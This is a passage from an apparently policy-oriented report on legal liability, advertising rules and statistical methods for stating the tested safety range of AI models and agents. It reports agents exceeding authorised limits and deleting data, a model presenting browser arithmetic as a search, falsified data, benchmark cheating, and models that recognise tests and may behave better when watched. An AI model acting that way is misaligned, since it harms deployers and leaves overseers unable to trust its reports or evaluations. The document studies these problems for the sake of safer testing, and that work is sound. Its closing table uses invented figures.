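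To win a failure-to-warn claim in California, the family would have to show that the risk was known, or knowable from the science of the time, when OpenAI supplied the product. They would also have to show that the danger arose from a use or misuse OpenAI could reasonably foresee, that ordinary users would not have recognised it, and that the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in the harm. OpenAI's blog post is mostly relevant to the first requirement, but OpenAI published it more than four months after Adam died, without stating when it had discovered the problem. The post helps the family if OpenAI already knew in early 2025. Otherwise, they would need other evidence that the risk was knowable.

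OpenAI would find it harder to deny that long conversations were foreseeable, since ChatGPT lets a conversation continue for hundreds of messages and teenagers' heavy use of chatbots was widely known. The family may have more trouble proving causation. They would have to persuade a jury that a warning about long conversations would have changed what Adam or his parents did, and a sentence deep inside a system card almost certainly wouldn't have. A notice in the app after two hours, or an alert to a parent, is more likely to reach someone who can help.

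Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, has since announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI in the same court, on October 16, 2026. One is over the death of a 15-year-old. Two days earlier, eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). All of these suits rest on allegations, and a general weakness in long conversations may be irrelevant to some of them.

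American courts also haven't resolved whether a chatbot is a "product" under liability law. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies over the app's design, but not over the ideas expressed in it. The parties later settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

### The European directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether people install it or use it over the internet. EU countries must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and the new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after that date. The cut-off may be hard to apply to a model that came out in November and receives regular updates, since the directive can treat a substantially modified product as new.

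An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use, which can include some kinds of misuse. The preamble gives the example of misuse that can be expected from children. The manufacturer of a chatbot that permits unlimited conversation would have a weak defence if it argued that the user had talked to it for too long.

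Under the preamble, a manufacturer also can't make a defective product safe merely by listing every conceivable side effect. By the same logic, a developer couldn't excuse dangerous advice at message 101 with a notice that nobody had tested the chatbot beyond 100 messages, if the public could reasonably expect better. Manufacturers can't use a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person either.

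Ignorance of a defect gives a developer only a little more protection. In most EU countries, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect. This depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a company can't escape liability just because it didn't look. Now that experiments on compaction have been published, a developer could hardly argue that it was impossible to discover that an agent might lose its instructions. Courts can also order a manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence and presume a defect if it refuses, so records of how long the safety tests ran could come out in a lawsuit even if the developer never published them.

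The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim under it. If an agent running overnight destroys a company's accounts, the company must rely on its contract or on national law.

### Protection, shield or shifted blame

Suppose a developer states that it tested whether its agent stays within its permissions for up to one hour, but no longer. A business runs the agent overnight, and it deletes the business's files. The statement would probably help the developer, because the business knew about the gap and went ahead. American product-liability law also tends to leave purely financial losses to contract law, and suppliers' contracts often cap what a customer can recover. But the statement also helps the business, which can demand a longer test before signing or write the stated range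 into the contract as a promise. If the agent then deletes files 20 minutes into a job, the business can point to the developer's stated one-hour range.

When the agent harms an outsider instead, such as a patient whose records it leaks, the statement makes the deployer's position worse. The deployer might otherwise argue that it relied on the developer's general assurances, but now the outsider's lawyer can ask why it ignored a plain warning. Shifting part of the blame to the deployer seems fair when it could have shortened or tested the job, but much less fair when the range is so narrow that every useful job falls outside it. A developer could state a tested range of ten minutes, sell mostly to customers with ten-hour jobs, and leave those customers bearing the risk.

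American law partly answers this question through its rules on product design. Under the influential *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a warning doesn't excuse a manufacturer that could reasonably have removed the danger with a safer design. A developer that controlled the harness and knew of an easy fix for rules lost in compaction, such as Chen's, but printed a warning instead would struggle to defend that choice.

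Developers may worry that publishing a tested range creates evidence against them. A recorded weakness at 500,000 tokens proves that the developer knew of it, while a developer that never tested can say it didn't know. This gives developers a reason not to test, but California's "knowable" standard and the European rule weaken that reason because both depend on what it was possible to find out. A developer that finds a problem and warns about it is also in a better position than one that finds it and says nothing.

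A stated range would protect a developer least when its own advertising promotes use outside that range. Under FDA's reasoning about drugs, Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 can work "for days" would show that the company intends the model to be used that way, and it would owe customers adequate directions for that use. Even without such a rule, a developer that sold a product for work lasting days would struggle to convince a court that a three-day job was misuse.

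Anthropic's claim resembles off-label promotion only in part. An off-label claim departs from a label that FDA has approved, and AI models have no approved label. In that respect, the AI market is more like the American drug market before 1938, when makers could sell a medicine without first showing that it was safe or effective. Anthropic's claim is also about what the model can do, so it may be true even if nobody tested the model's safety for that long. Whether a true claim can still mislead is a question of consumer-protection law.

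The Amarin ruling offers a way to handle such claims without banning them. Amarin could tell doctors its trial's results as long as it also told them what no trial had tested. A developer could likewise keep "for days" on its product page and state the length of its longest safety test next to that claim.

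## What do consumer-protection rules require of claims about specifications?

A seller can break consumer-protection law by advertising an accurate specification without making clear the conditions under which it holds. Regulators have penalised companies for doing this with results such as a phone surviving half an hour in a laboratory tank or an electric car covering its advertised distance on a warm day. The same laws cover claims about AI models.

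### What counts as misleading

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main American law against deceptive advertising. BBB National Programs' *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s* traces the agency's test to a letter it sent to Congress in 1983. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, which the FTC (2016) explains as likely to affect their conduct or decisions about a product. When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC judges reasonableness from that group's point of view. An advertiser can therefore assume more knowledge when addressing software engineers than when addressing teenagers.

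The test covers implied claims as well as express ones. According to the part of the letter reprinted by the Association of National Advertisers (ANA, 2024), the FTC looks at the whole advertisement, including which phrases appear side by side. If the wording doesn't settle what an advertisement implies, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as a consumer survey. When a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

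An omission is harder to challenge than an explicit claim, because nearly every advertisement leaves out something buyers would like to know, and the FTC doesn't treat every omission as deceptive. The problem is usually a half-truth, where what the seller does say makes the omission misleading.

A seller must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The FTC has applied this duty of substantiation alongside the deception test in areas such as food advertising. A claim made without evidence is unlawful even if it later turns out to be true. If an advertisement mentions tests, the seller must have those tests. Otherwise, the evidence required depends on factors such as the harm a false claim could do, the cost of checking it and what experts in the field would consider reasonable. A few good anecdotes probably wouldn't be enough to support a claim that an agent respects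 its permissions for ten hours, because testing costs little compared with the damage an agent could do to a company's accounts.

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading omissions. A trader may not leave out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision if the omission is likely to change that decision. Hiding the information, or giving it unclearly or too late, also counts as an omission. Authorities consider how much space or time the advertisement allowed, and they can require the trader to prove factual claims.

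The directive protects consumers, though Italy extends it to very small businesses. A separate EU directive protects businesses from misleading advertising but has no equivalent article on omissions. A consumer who subscribes to a chatbot is therefore more clearly protected against a developer's omissions than a company that buys an agent.

### Figures that held only under some conditions

| Product | Claim | Conditions behind it | What the seller left unclear | Outcome |
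|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home amplifiers, United States | Power in watts | Settings that each manufacturer chose | Other settings gave much lower figures | FTC fixed the settings in 2024; no fine |
| Samsung Galaxy phones, Australia | Suitable for pools and the sea | 1.5 m of still fresh water for 30 minutes | The charging port could corrode after a swim | A$14 million penalty and A$200,000 in costs (2022) |
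| Apple iPhones, Italy | Water-resistant to 1–4 m, depending on the model, for 30 minutes | Laboratory tests in still, pure water | The figures didn't describe ordinary use | €10 million fine, partly for refusing warranty repairs (2020) |
| Tesla Model 3 Long Range, South Korea | More than 446.1 km on one charge | 20–30°C | 220.7 km in town at −6.7°C | 2.85 billion won fine, about US$2.2 million, partly for other claims (2023) |
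| Workado's AI detector, United States | 98% accurate | A model built to classify academic writing | 53% accurate on general text | Order against unsupported claims; no fine (2025) |

Samsung's phone advertisements showed a surfer diving under a wave and promised "an underwater selfie in your future". The phones had passed the standard test for their water-resistance rating, and the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Samsung Electronics Australia Pty Ltd* (2022) also lists tests in salt, chlorinated and soapy water. The danger arose if an owner later charged the phone with pool or sea water still in the port. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission reviewed hundreds of complaints from owners, many of whom said their phones had stopped working entirely.

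Samsung's parent company had been trying to reduce this corrosion since before the phones went on sale. The case is therefore more relevant to a weakness that an AI developer has found, such as refusals that weaken at 500,000 tokens, than to a context length the developer never tested.

In Italy, Apple's disclaimer strengthened the case against the company. The competition authority considered it misleading to exclude liquid damage from the warranty while advertising water resistance so prominently. A developer could face a similar objection if it advertised that its model could work unsupervised for days but disclaimed all reliability in its terms of service.

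Software updates can also raise the problem of unstated conditions. In an earlier case, the Italian Competition Authority objected that Apple hadn't told iPhone owners about faults that a new operating system could cause in common conditions of use, particularly on phones with worn batteries. An administrative court in Rome upheld the authority's decision. AI developers also update products that customers already rely on, and a change to compaction could make an agent lose instructions it used to keep.

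KED Global's figures for Tesla imply a range loss of about 50.5% in the cold. Tesla's wording contributed to the problem. According to CarExpert's *Tesla fined by Korean regulator for cold weather range claims*, the company's Korean website promised "more than" a given distance, which presented a good result as a minimum, while its American one said "up to". Electrek reports that Tesla's range figure came from the standard WLTP test, so using an official procedure didn't protect the company from a penalty for what it left out.

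*Tesla Fined 2.8 Billion Won for Falsifying Driving Range* (Lee) reports that Korea's fine also covered claims about charging speed and fuel savings, so its size is weak evidence of how seriously Korea took the range claim alone. The Italian Competition Authority has since investigated Tesla, BYD, Stellantis and Volkswagen over what they tell buyers about driving range and battery wear.

Workado is the closest of these cases to the question of tested conditions for AI, because it concerned the range of text that the company's AI detector could handle. Workado told customers it had developed the detector with material such as blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the model could effectively classify only academic writing, and that it did little better than a coin toss in independent testing on general text. The settlement requires Workado to have reliable evidence for future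 claims about how well its detectors work, and to email customers about the case.

The FTC has brought cases over exaggerated claims about AI under both the Biden and the second Trump administrations. But in December 2025, it withdrew an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, partly because it considered the order an undue burden on AI innovation. Rytr's case was about what customers might do with its tool, while Workado's was about what the company said its own product could do. A case over a false claim about the range of conditions in which a model was tested would be much more like Workado's.

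President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws told the FTC to explain how its ban on deception applies to AI models. That instruction was mainly about state laws that might force models to change truthful answers, not about advertising.

### Does a capacity claim imply a safety claim?

An engineer who sees a one-million-token context window listed in Claude Fable 5.2's specifications would probably read the figure only as a size limit. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it also made a claim about the quality of the work, saying that the model "stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks". Anthropic supported this claim with results from a card game in which the model kept notes.

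Neither statement mentions refusals. To treat them as deceptive on that point, the FTC would probably need a survey in which a significant share of likely customers took them to mean that the model's refusals remain reliable at full context length. It would then have to show that this reliability mattered to those customers. It might not matter to a company that summarises its own contracts, but it would more likely matter to one that runs a public chatbot and keeps months of conversation in context.

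Anthropic's claim about autonomous work in the same announcement is more likely to imply something about safety. Anthropic said that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could work autonomously for longer than any earlier Claude models, and it opened the announcement by describing Fable 5 as a model "that we've made safe for general use". A customer who read both statements could reasonably conclude that it was safe to leave Fable 5 working alone for a long time.

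Anthropic could answer that the announcement makes the meaning of "safe" clear. Most of the announcement's discussion of safety concerns safeguards against people who want help with hacking or biological weapons. It also reports a low level of misaligned behaviour and refers readers to the system card for the full assessment, but it doesn't give the length of the test tasks. Anthropic's answer would persuade a specialist more easily than the owner of a small firm.

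The argument that a capacity claim also implies safety rests on fitness for purpose. The FTC wrote in its 1983 letter that selling a product implies that it is fit for the purposes for which it is sold. If an agent finishes a three-day migration but deletes an unrelated database on the second day, most customers would say that it failed at the job. Regulators have also inferred a good deal from the name of a capability. *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (California DMV, 2025) announced the department's decision that Tesla had used the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleadingly.

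The opposing argument is that buyers understand the difference between what a product can do and what it can do safely. A carmaker that advertises a top speed of 250 km/h isn't telling customers that this speed is safe on every road. Caveats can also limit what a claim implies. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) reports that investors lost a case over Tesla's driving technology, partly because the company had said it needed a "fully attentive driver". But that was a securities case, and investors who study a company's statements aren't typical car buyers.

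The FTC has limited the argument from fitness. In 1984, it considered International Harvester tractors whose hot fuel could erupt from the tank when someone removed the cap. It decided that the company's silence wasn't deceptive, because the accidents were too rare to make the tractors unfit for ordinary use. But it found the failure to warn unfair, which is a separate violation. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. An unfairness claim could be a better way than a deception claim to challenge a developer that stays silent about a rare but disastrous failure.

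Whether "works autonomously for days" implies that the agent stays within its limits for that long matters most when nobody has tested it. If the phrase does imply this, the developer needs evidence before it advertises, and a lack of tests is a violation even if the agent would have stayed within its limits. Otherwise, the developer has no duty to substantiate anything about limits.

Whether a claim about a specification also covers safety probably depends on the safety behaviour. Staying within authorised limits and reporting honestly are part of doing a job unsupervised, so a claim that a model can work autonomously "for days" plausibly covers both. Refusing a persistent user's request for help with a weapon is not part of accepting a million tokens, so a claim about the size of a context window probably does not cover it. A regulator would find it much easier to build a case on the first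 claim than on the second.

### When the developer mentions safety itself

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra explicitly claims that Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safety training, "including across longer trajectories". OpenAI says it bases this on offline tests and on internal and external jailbreak testing, so the substantiation rule requires it to have test results that support the claim. Tests that compared the two models only on short conversations wouldn't be enough.

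OpenAI may well have the right tests, but the overview doesn't define "longer", which could mean 20 steps or 2,000. The claim also compares two models without giving a failure rate for either. Suppose attackers succeed against Sol in 10% of short attempts and 40% of long ones, and against Astra in 2% and 20%. Astra would be more robust at both lengths, as OpenAI claims, yet long attacks on it would succeed ten times as often as short ones. A customer could easily take the claim to mean that attack length no longer mattered.

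OpenAI is much more exact about length when it reports capability than when it reports safety. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% at finding information in inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% in inputs of 512,000 to a million. A safety claim that specified the same two ranges would be far more useful than one that refers to "longer trajectories".

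The announcement also shows how the choice of test can affect a headline figure. It says that Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, and Astra in 0%. A customer who read only the announcement would see that they can delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment", but wouldn't learn of the 12% rate that the UK AI Security Institute found in a different test with unclear instructions.

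### Separate cases or a standard test

For decades, a 1974 FTC rule let American amplifier makers choose three important test conditions as long as they disclosed them: the electrical load, the range of sound frequencies and the permitted distortion. The rule fixed other conditions, such as the minimum air temperature. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Relating to Power Output Claims for Amplifiers* (2024) explains why this approach failed. One amplifier might produce 550 watts into a 2-ohm load but only 215 watts into an 8-ohm load. From 2000, sellers could also omit the three values from media advertising, though not from brochures and specification sheets.

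FTC staff found dozens of cases in which sellers advertised the same equipment with significantly different power ratings. The FTC concluded that disclosing test conditions was "unlikely to prevent deceptive power output claims", because the average buyer couldn't do the calculations needed to compare them. Anyone who proposes that AI developers disclose their test conditions has to answer this objection.

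A company planning a ten-hour job can see, without converting anything, that a one-hour test is too short. The objection is stronger when a customer wants to compare two developers, because "tested for eight hours" could describe an easy test or a hard one.

The amended rule sets all three test conditions. Makers must test at 8 ohms across the full range of human hearing, with no more than 1% distortion and noise, after the amplifier has run at full rated power for at least five minutes. They must label the result "FTC Power Output Rating", display it more prominently than any other power figure, and keep it out of footnotes. They can still advertise other ratings if they add the sentence "This rating was not tested under the FTC standard". The FTC first proposed "does not meet the FTC standard", which could suggest that the product had failed. It changed the wording after the Consumer Technology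 Association, an industry group, objected that the phrase would disparage accepted international standards.

Choosing the test conditions was difficult even for amplifiers, a mature technology. The FTC first proposed a distortion limit of 0.1%, then raised it after commenters warned that many amplifiers, especially those with vacuum tubes, couldn't qualify. Nobody gave the FTC evidence of how people use systems with many speakers at home, so for those systems it kept its existing minimum of driving the two front channels together. After the rule was final, the Washington Legal Foundation (2024) urged the FTC not to apply it to products that companies had already made, and the Consumer Technology Association asked for clarification or an amendment.

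The revision lasted from December 2020, when the FTC asked for comments, until August 2024. Anthropic released three versions of Fable in under six months, so an AI rule that specified particular attacks or harnesses could be out of date before it took effect. A standard test for AI would have to allow for that.

Enforcing the law one case at a time doesn't require a regulator to design a test in advance, but it can be just as slow. Samsung's misleading advertisements began in March 2016, and the penalty came in July 2022, more than four years after Samsung had started selling phones without the fault. ACCC's *Samsung in court for misleading phone water resistance advertisements* announced a lawsuit over more than 300 advertisements, but Samsung eventually admitted that nine were misleading. Samsung had sold more than 3.1 million of the phones, so the penalty came to about A$4.50 per phone,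 compared with an average launch price of A$1,127. Neither side could estimate how many phones had corroded or how much Samsung had gained.

A trade rule also lets the FTC seek a civil penalty from a company that knowingly breaks it. Without such a rule, the FTC generally can't seek one for a company's first deceptive claim, which helps explain why Workado paid nothing.

The Amplifier Rule applies only when a seller makes a claim about power or sound quality, so a manufacturer that doesn't want to run the test can leave such claims out. An AI rule could similarly require a developer that advertises days of autonomous work to publish a standard safety result for long jobs beside the claim. Vaguer words such as "long-running" might not avoid the duty, since the Amplifier Rule also covers indirect claims. Developers would find it harder to omit the size of the context window, because customers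 need that number to use the model. A rule that required the tested length to appear next to it would therefore reach almost every developer.

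## How could a tested range be measured and written down?

An agent that passes 100 test runs without a failure may still fail nearly 3% of the time. After $n$ independent runs with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$, as with the clean results in Anthropic's browsing test. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

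When a test does find failures, the uncertainty runs in both directions. OpenAI's dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 runs when a task's permissions changed partway through, which is a success rate of 92%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit such a result:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

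Here $\hat p$ is 45/49, $n$ is 49, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 81% to 97%, so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. A deployer who planned for the observed 8% failure rate might see more than twice as many failures.

Both calculations assume independent runs, but testers often repeat scenarios. If a tester runs each scenario $m$ times and the results within a scenario have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ runs carry about as much information as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With 30 scenarios, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.3, the 300 runs carry about as much information as 81 independent ones. If none of them fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3.6%, compared with 1% for 300 independent runs. Adding scenarios usually helps more than repeating the old ones.

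### A grid of 80 combinations

Suppose a developer wants to test one safety behaviour at five context lengths, with four tool setups and four job lengths (five minutes, 30 minutes, one hour and four hours). That makes 80 combinations, or cells. At 300 runs per cell, the developer needs 24,000 runs. The 20 cells with four-hour jobs make up only a quarter of the runs but take 24,000 hours of agent time.

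A developer that can run 1,000 agents at once could finish those long jobs in a day, so the main obstacle is cost. If an hour of agent work costs $10, the four-hour cells would cost $240,000. A large developer could afford that for a major release, but perhaps not for every update.

Even in the full grid, differences between cells can be due to chance. If the true failure rate were 0.5% in every cell, about 18 of the 80 cells would show no failures and the rest would show at least one. A map of the results would seem to have safe and unsafe regions even though the failure rate was the same everywhere. The 1% limit also applies to each clean cell separately. To be 95% confident that it holds in all 80 clean cells together, the developer would need about 735 runs in each.

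One way to reduce the number of runs is to test a random 20 of the 80 cells, which takes 6,000 runs, and assume that the rest are similar. This works reasonably well for widespread problems. The sample will miss every bad cell only about 9% of the time if there are eight of them, but 75% of the time if there is just one.

Another option is to fit a trend to the results, for example

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\ln L+c\ln T+d_s$$

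where $p$ is the failure rate, $L$ is the length in tokens, $T$ is the duration and $d_s$ is an adjustment for each tool setup. The developer then has to estimate only six numbers, not 80 separate rates, and each run helps to estimate several of them. But the equation assumes that risk changes smoothly with length and duration, and that adding a browser multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor in a short job as in a long one. Compaction could easily break the first assumption, because an agent may keep all its rules until the first summary and then lose one. The developer should therefore measure on both sides of the point where compaction begins, and hold back a few cells to see whether the equation predicts them.

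Testing only the corners of the grid means combining the shortest and longest inputs with the shortest and longest jobs in every tool setup. This takes 16 cells and 4,800 runs, but it finds the worst behaviour only if that behaviour occurs at an extreme. A test at the two ends would have missed the dip in DeepSeek-V3.1's refusals that Hadeliya and colleagues found at intermediate lengths.

A two-stage test relies less on assumptions like these. The first stage could use 50 runs in every cell, or 4,000 in total. A cell with a 10% failure rate would then show at least one failure 99.5% of the time. The developer could then do 300 fresh runs in the suspicious cells and in the ones that customers use most. The published rate should come from the fresh runs alone, because some cells will look suspicious only by chance. The first stage still takes a lot of agent time, including 4,000 hours for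 the four-hour cells, and it can't detect rare failures.

### Replaying real work

A developer can start from work that people have already given to its models instead of choosing cells. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) explains how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of real conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next response. An automated grader then checks the responses for misbehaviour. After the release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real traffic to see how well the test predicted the model's behaviour.

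The forecasts are useful but uneven. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that they were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. OpenAI also says it can't expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

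For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI applied the method to 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each earlier conversation fixed and had Astra produce a new final turn in the normal Codex harness. Another language model simulated the tools' replies. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. That is 0.063%, with a Wilson interval of roughly 0.04% to 0.09%. The monitor also raised 73 such flags for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks.

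This sample is large enough to measure a rare failure. A developer could sort the tasks by length, tools and number of compactions, and report a rate for each group. But the groups that matter most for a tested range might be small. If 1% of the tasks had more than 200,000 tokens of history, there would be about 542 of them. Even if none of those were flagged, the upper limit on their flag rate would be 0.55%, almost nine times the average for all tasks.

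Holding the earlier conversation fixed also keeps the new model's own mistakes out of the history it responds to. Suppose a model oversteps its permissions in one turn in 1,000 until it first does so, and in one turn in five after that. If the replayed histories contain no oversteps, the simulation will measure the one-in-1,000 rate and forecast 0.1 oversteps per 100-turn job. When the model works through all 100 turns itself, the average is about 1.05, because an early overstep leads to many more.

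The error can also go the other way, because older models wrote the histories that Astra continued, and a newer model can pick up bad behavior from an older one. Either way, the simulation tests how a model behaves late in a task that another model started. It also doesn't show whether a model given a good summary would have written one itself.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replaying one response may miss how a model and a user adapt to each other. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't improve their estimates much. But their main forecasts were for ChatGPT conversations, where a model has fewer chances to change its surroundings than an agent with access to files. A developer could check for drift by having the model complete a few hundred long jobs from the beginning and comparing its late turns with the replayed ones.

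Simulated tools limit the results in a similar way. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes tests of customer-service agents at Nubank, a digital bank, in which batches of 100 simulated jobs finished in under ten minutes. The tests caught faulty tool calls before customers encountered them. But they used made-up replies for tools that change data, so they couldn't show what would happen when a real system responded slowly or kept the effects of an earlier action. A statement of tested range should therefore specify which tools were real.

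### When the model suspects a test

Every failure rate in a statement of tested range comes from a test, and a model that recognises the test may behave differently in deployment. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

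A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. In the worst case, though, a model that considers this possibility always behaves well. Suppose a developer sees no failures in 300 runs, and the model considered that it might be in a test in 96% of them. In the worst case, only the other 12 runs are evidence about ordinary use, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 22%.

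More runs narrow the interval but don't remove this problem. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.11% to 0.27%. But Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples across Apollo's tests, depending on how much reasoning it did. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

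A test can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work at OpenAI. All six did better in the real work. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured moved the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct or wrong. A model that treats a test as being about finishing the job no matter what may ignore a warning that it would respect in real work.

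In an informal experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence at the start of a task, telling models that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may explain the apparent conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's result. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the task was an obvious trap, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary jobs. Still, the two versions of Fable differed enough that a correction for one may not suit the other.

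Replaying real work makes a test harder for a model to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of several traditional tests. Replaying seems to work less well for agents. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%, although a mix of other models had produced that traffic. Long simulated jobs may be especially easy to recognise, because each tool reply gives the model another chance to notice a mistake in the simulation.

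A developer can't remove this uncertainty, but it can report how often the model suspected it was being tested, separately for short and long jobs. It can also repeat some runs with an added sentence that reveals the test's purpose, and publish the difference in failure rates. A large difference would be a reason for deployers not to rely on the main result, while a small one would be only mildly reassuring, because the model might have guessed the purpose without the added sentence.

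Failures deserve more weight than clean results here. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer who followed that advice would include such failures in the published failure rate and not excuse them as play-acting.

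### Formats from chips and cars

Datasheets for electronic components already give two kinds of limit. One for a small chip might recommend a supply of 2.7 to 5.5 volts and give an absolute maximum of 6 volts. The manufacturer's performance figures apply within the recommended range. Between 5.5 and 6 volts, the chip should not be damaged but may not work properly. Above 6 volts, it may be permanently damaged.

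An AI developer could similarly recommend a maximum of 200,000 tokens for a model that accepts a million. The million-token limit is only where the software stops accepting text, and a model can become unsafe long before that without any visible sign. A statement of tested range therefore also needs to give the longest input the developer tested, for the same reason that Ambien's label gives both the recommended dose and the higher doses in its trials.

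Datasheets also list the test conditions beside each figure and separate typical values from guaranteed ones. Some manufacturers mark figures they derived from the design and didn't measure on every chip. AI developers could mark their estimates the same way. If a developer expects refusals to hold at 300,000 tokens because they held at 200,000 and 500,000, it could publish that estimate and mark it as unmeasured.

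A self-driving car's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to drive in, shows how to describe combinations of conditions. A car might be able to drive itself at 100 km/h on a dry motorway but only at 60 km/h in rain, so a single maximum speed would be misleading. A developer could similarly write that a model was tested with "up to 500,000 tokens without tools, and up to 150,000 with a browser". The safest rule for conditions the description doesn't mention is to treat them as untested, which also saves the developer from listing every untested language, trade and tool.

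Developers could adapt an existing checklist to record the details of each test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, written in consultation with 23 experts. Developers following it should report the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and any results under alternative conditions. If a model graded the answers, they should also say whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other automated graders. They can give sensitive details to an independent body that vouches for them publicly. The summary checklist has no separate line for context length or task duration, but a developer could add both without changing the rest.

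A statement of tested range should have an expiry date and lapse sooner if the model or its harness changes. Old results can be a decent guess for a new version. When Williams and colleagues forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue did about as well overall as their simulation. But that assumption fails when a behaviour changes substantially, and a deployer can't know in advance which behaviours those will be.

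### A sample statement

The developer of an invented model, Heron 3.1, might publish the following half page. The numbers are made up, but the intervals are calculated from them.

We tested the November 20, 2026 build of Heron 3.1 in Heron Agent 2.4, with the default system prompt and with compaction at 150,000 tokens in agent jobs. The product accepts up to 1,000,000 tokens and sets no time limit on jobs. We recommend ending chats at 200,000 tokens and having a person check an agent's work every hour.

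| Behaviour | Tested conditions | Failures | Failure rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Chat, no tools, 10,000 tokens | 3 of 600 | 0.5% (0.2–1.5%) |
| Refusing harmful requests | Chat, no tools, 200,000 tokens | 4 of 600 | 0.7% (0.3–1.7%) |
| Refusing harmful requests | Chat, no tools, 500,000 tokens | 48 of 600 | 8.0% (6.1–10.4%) |
| Staying within authorised limits | Files and email, 1-hour jobs, 0–1 compactions | 0 of 300 | 0% (below 1.0%) |
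| Staying within authorised limits | Files and email, 4-hour jobs, 3–6 compactions | 9 of 300 | 3.0% (1.6–5.6%) |
| Resisting planted instructions | Browser, 1-hour jobs, 0–1 compactions | 2 of 300 | 0.7% (0.2–2.4%) |
| Reporting honestly | Files and email, 1-hour jobs, 0–1 compactions | 6 of 300 | 2.0% (0.9–4.3%) |

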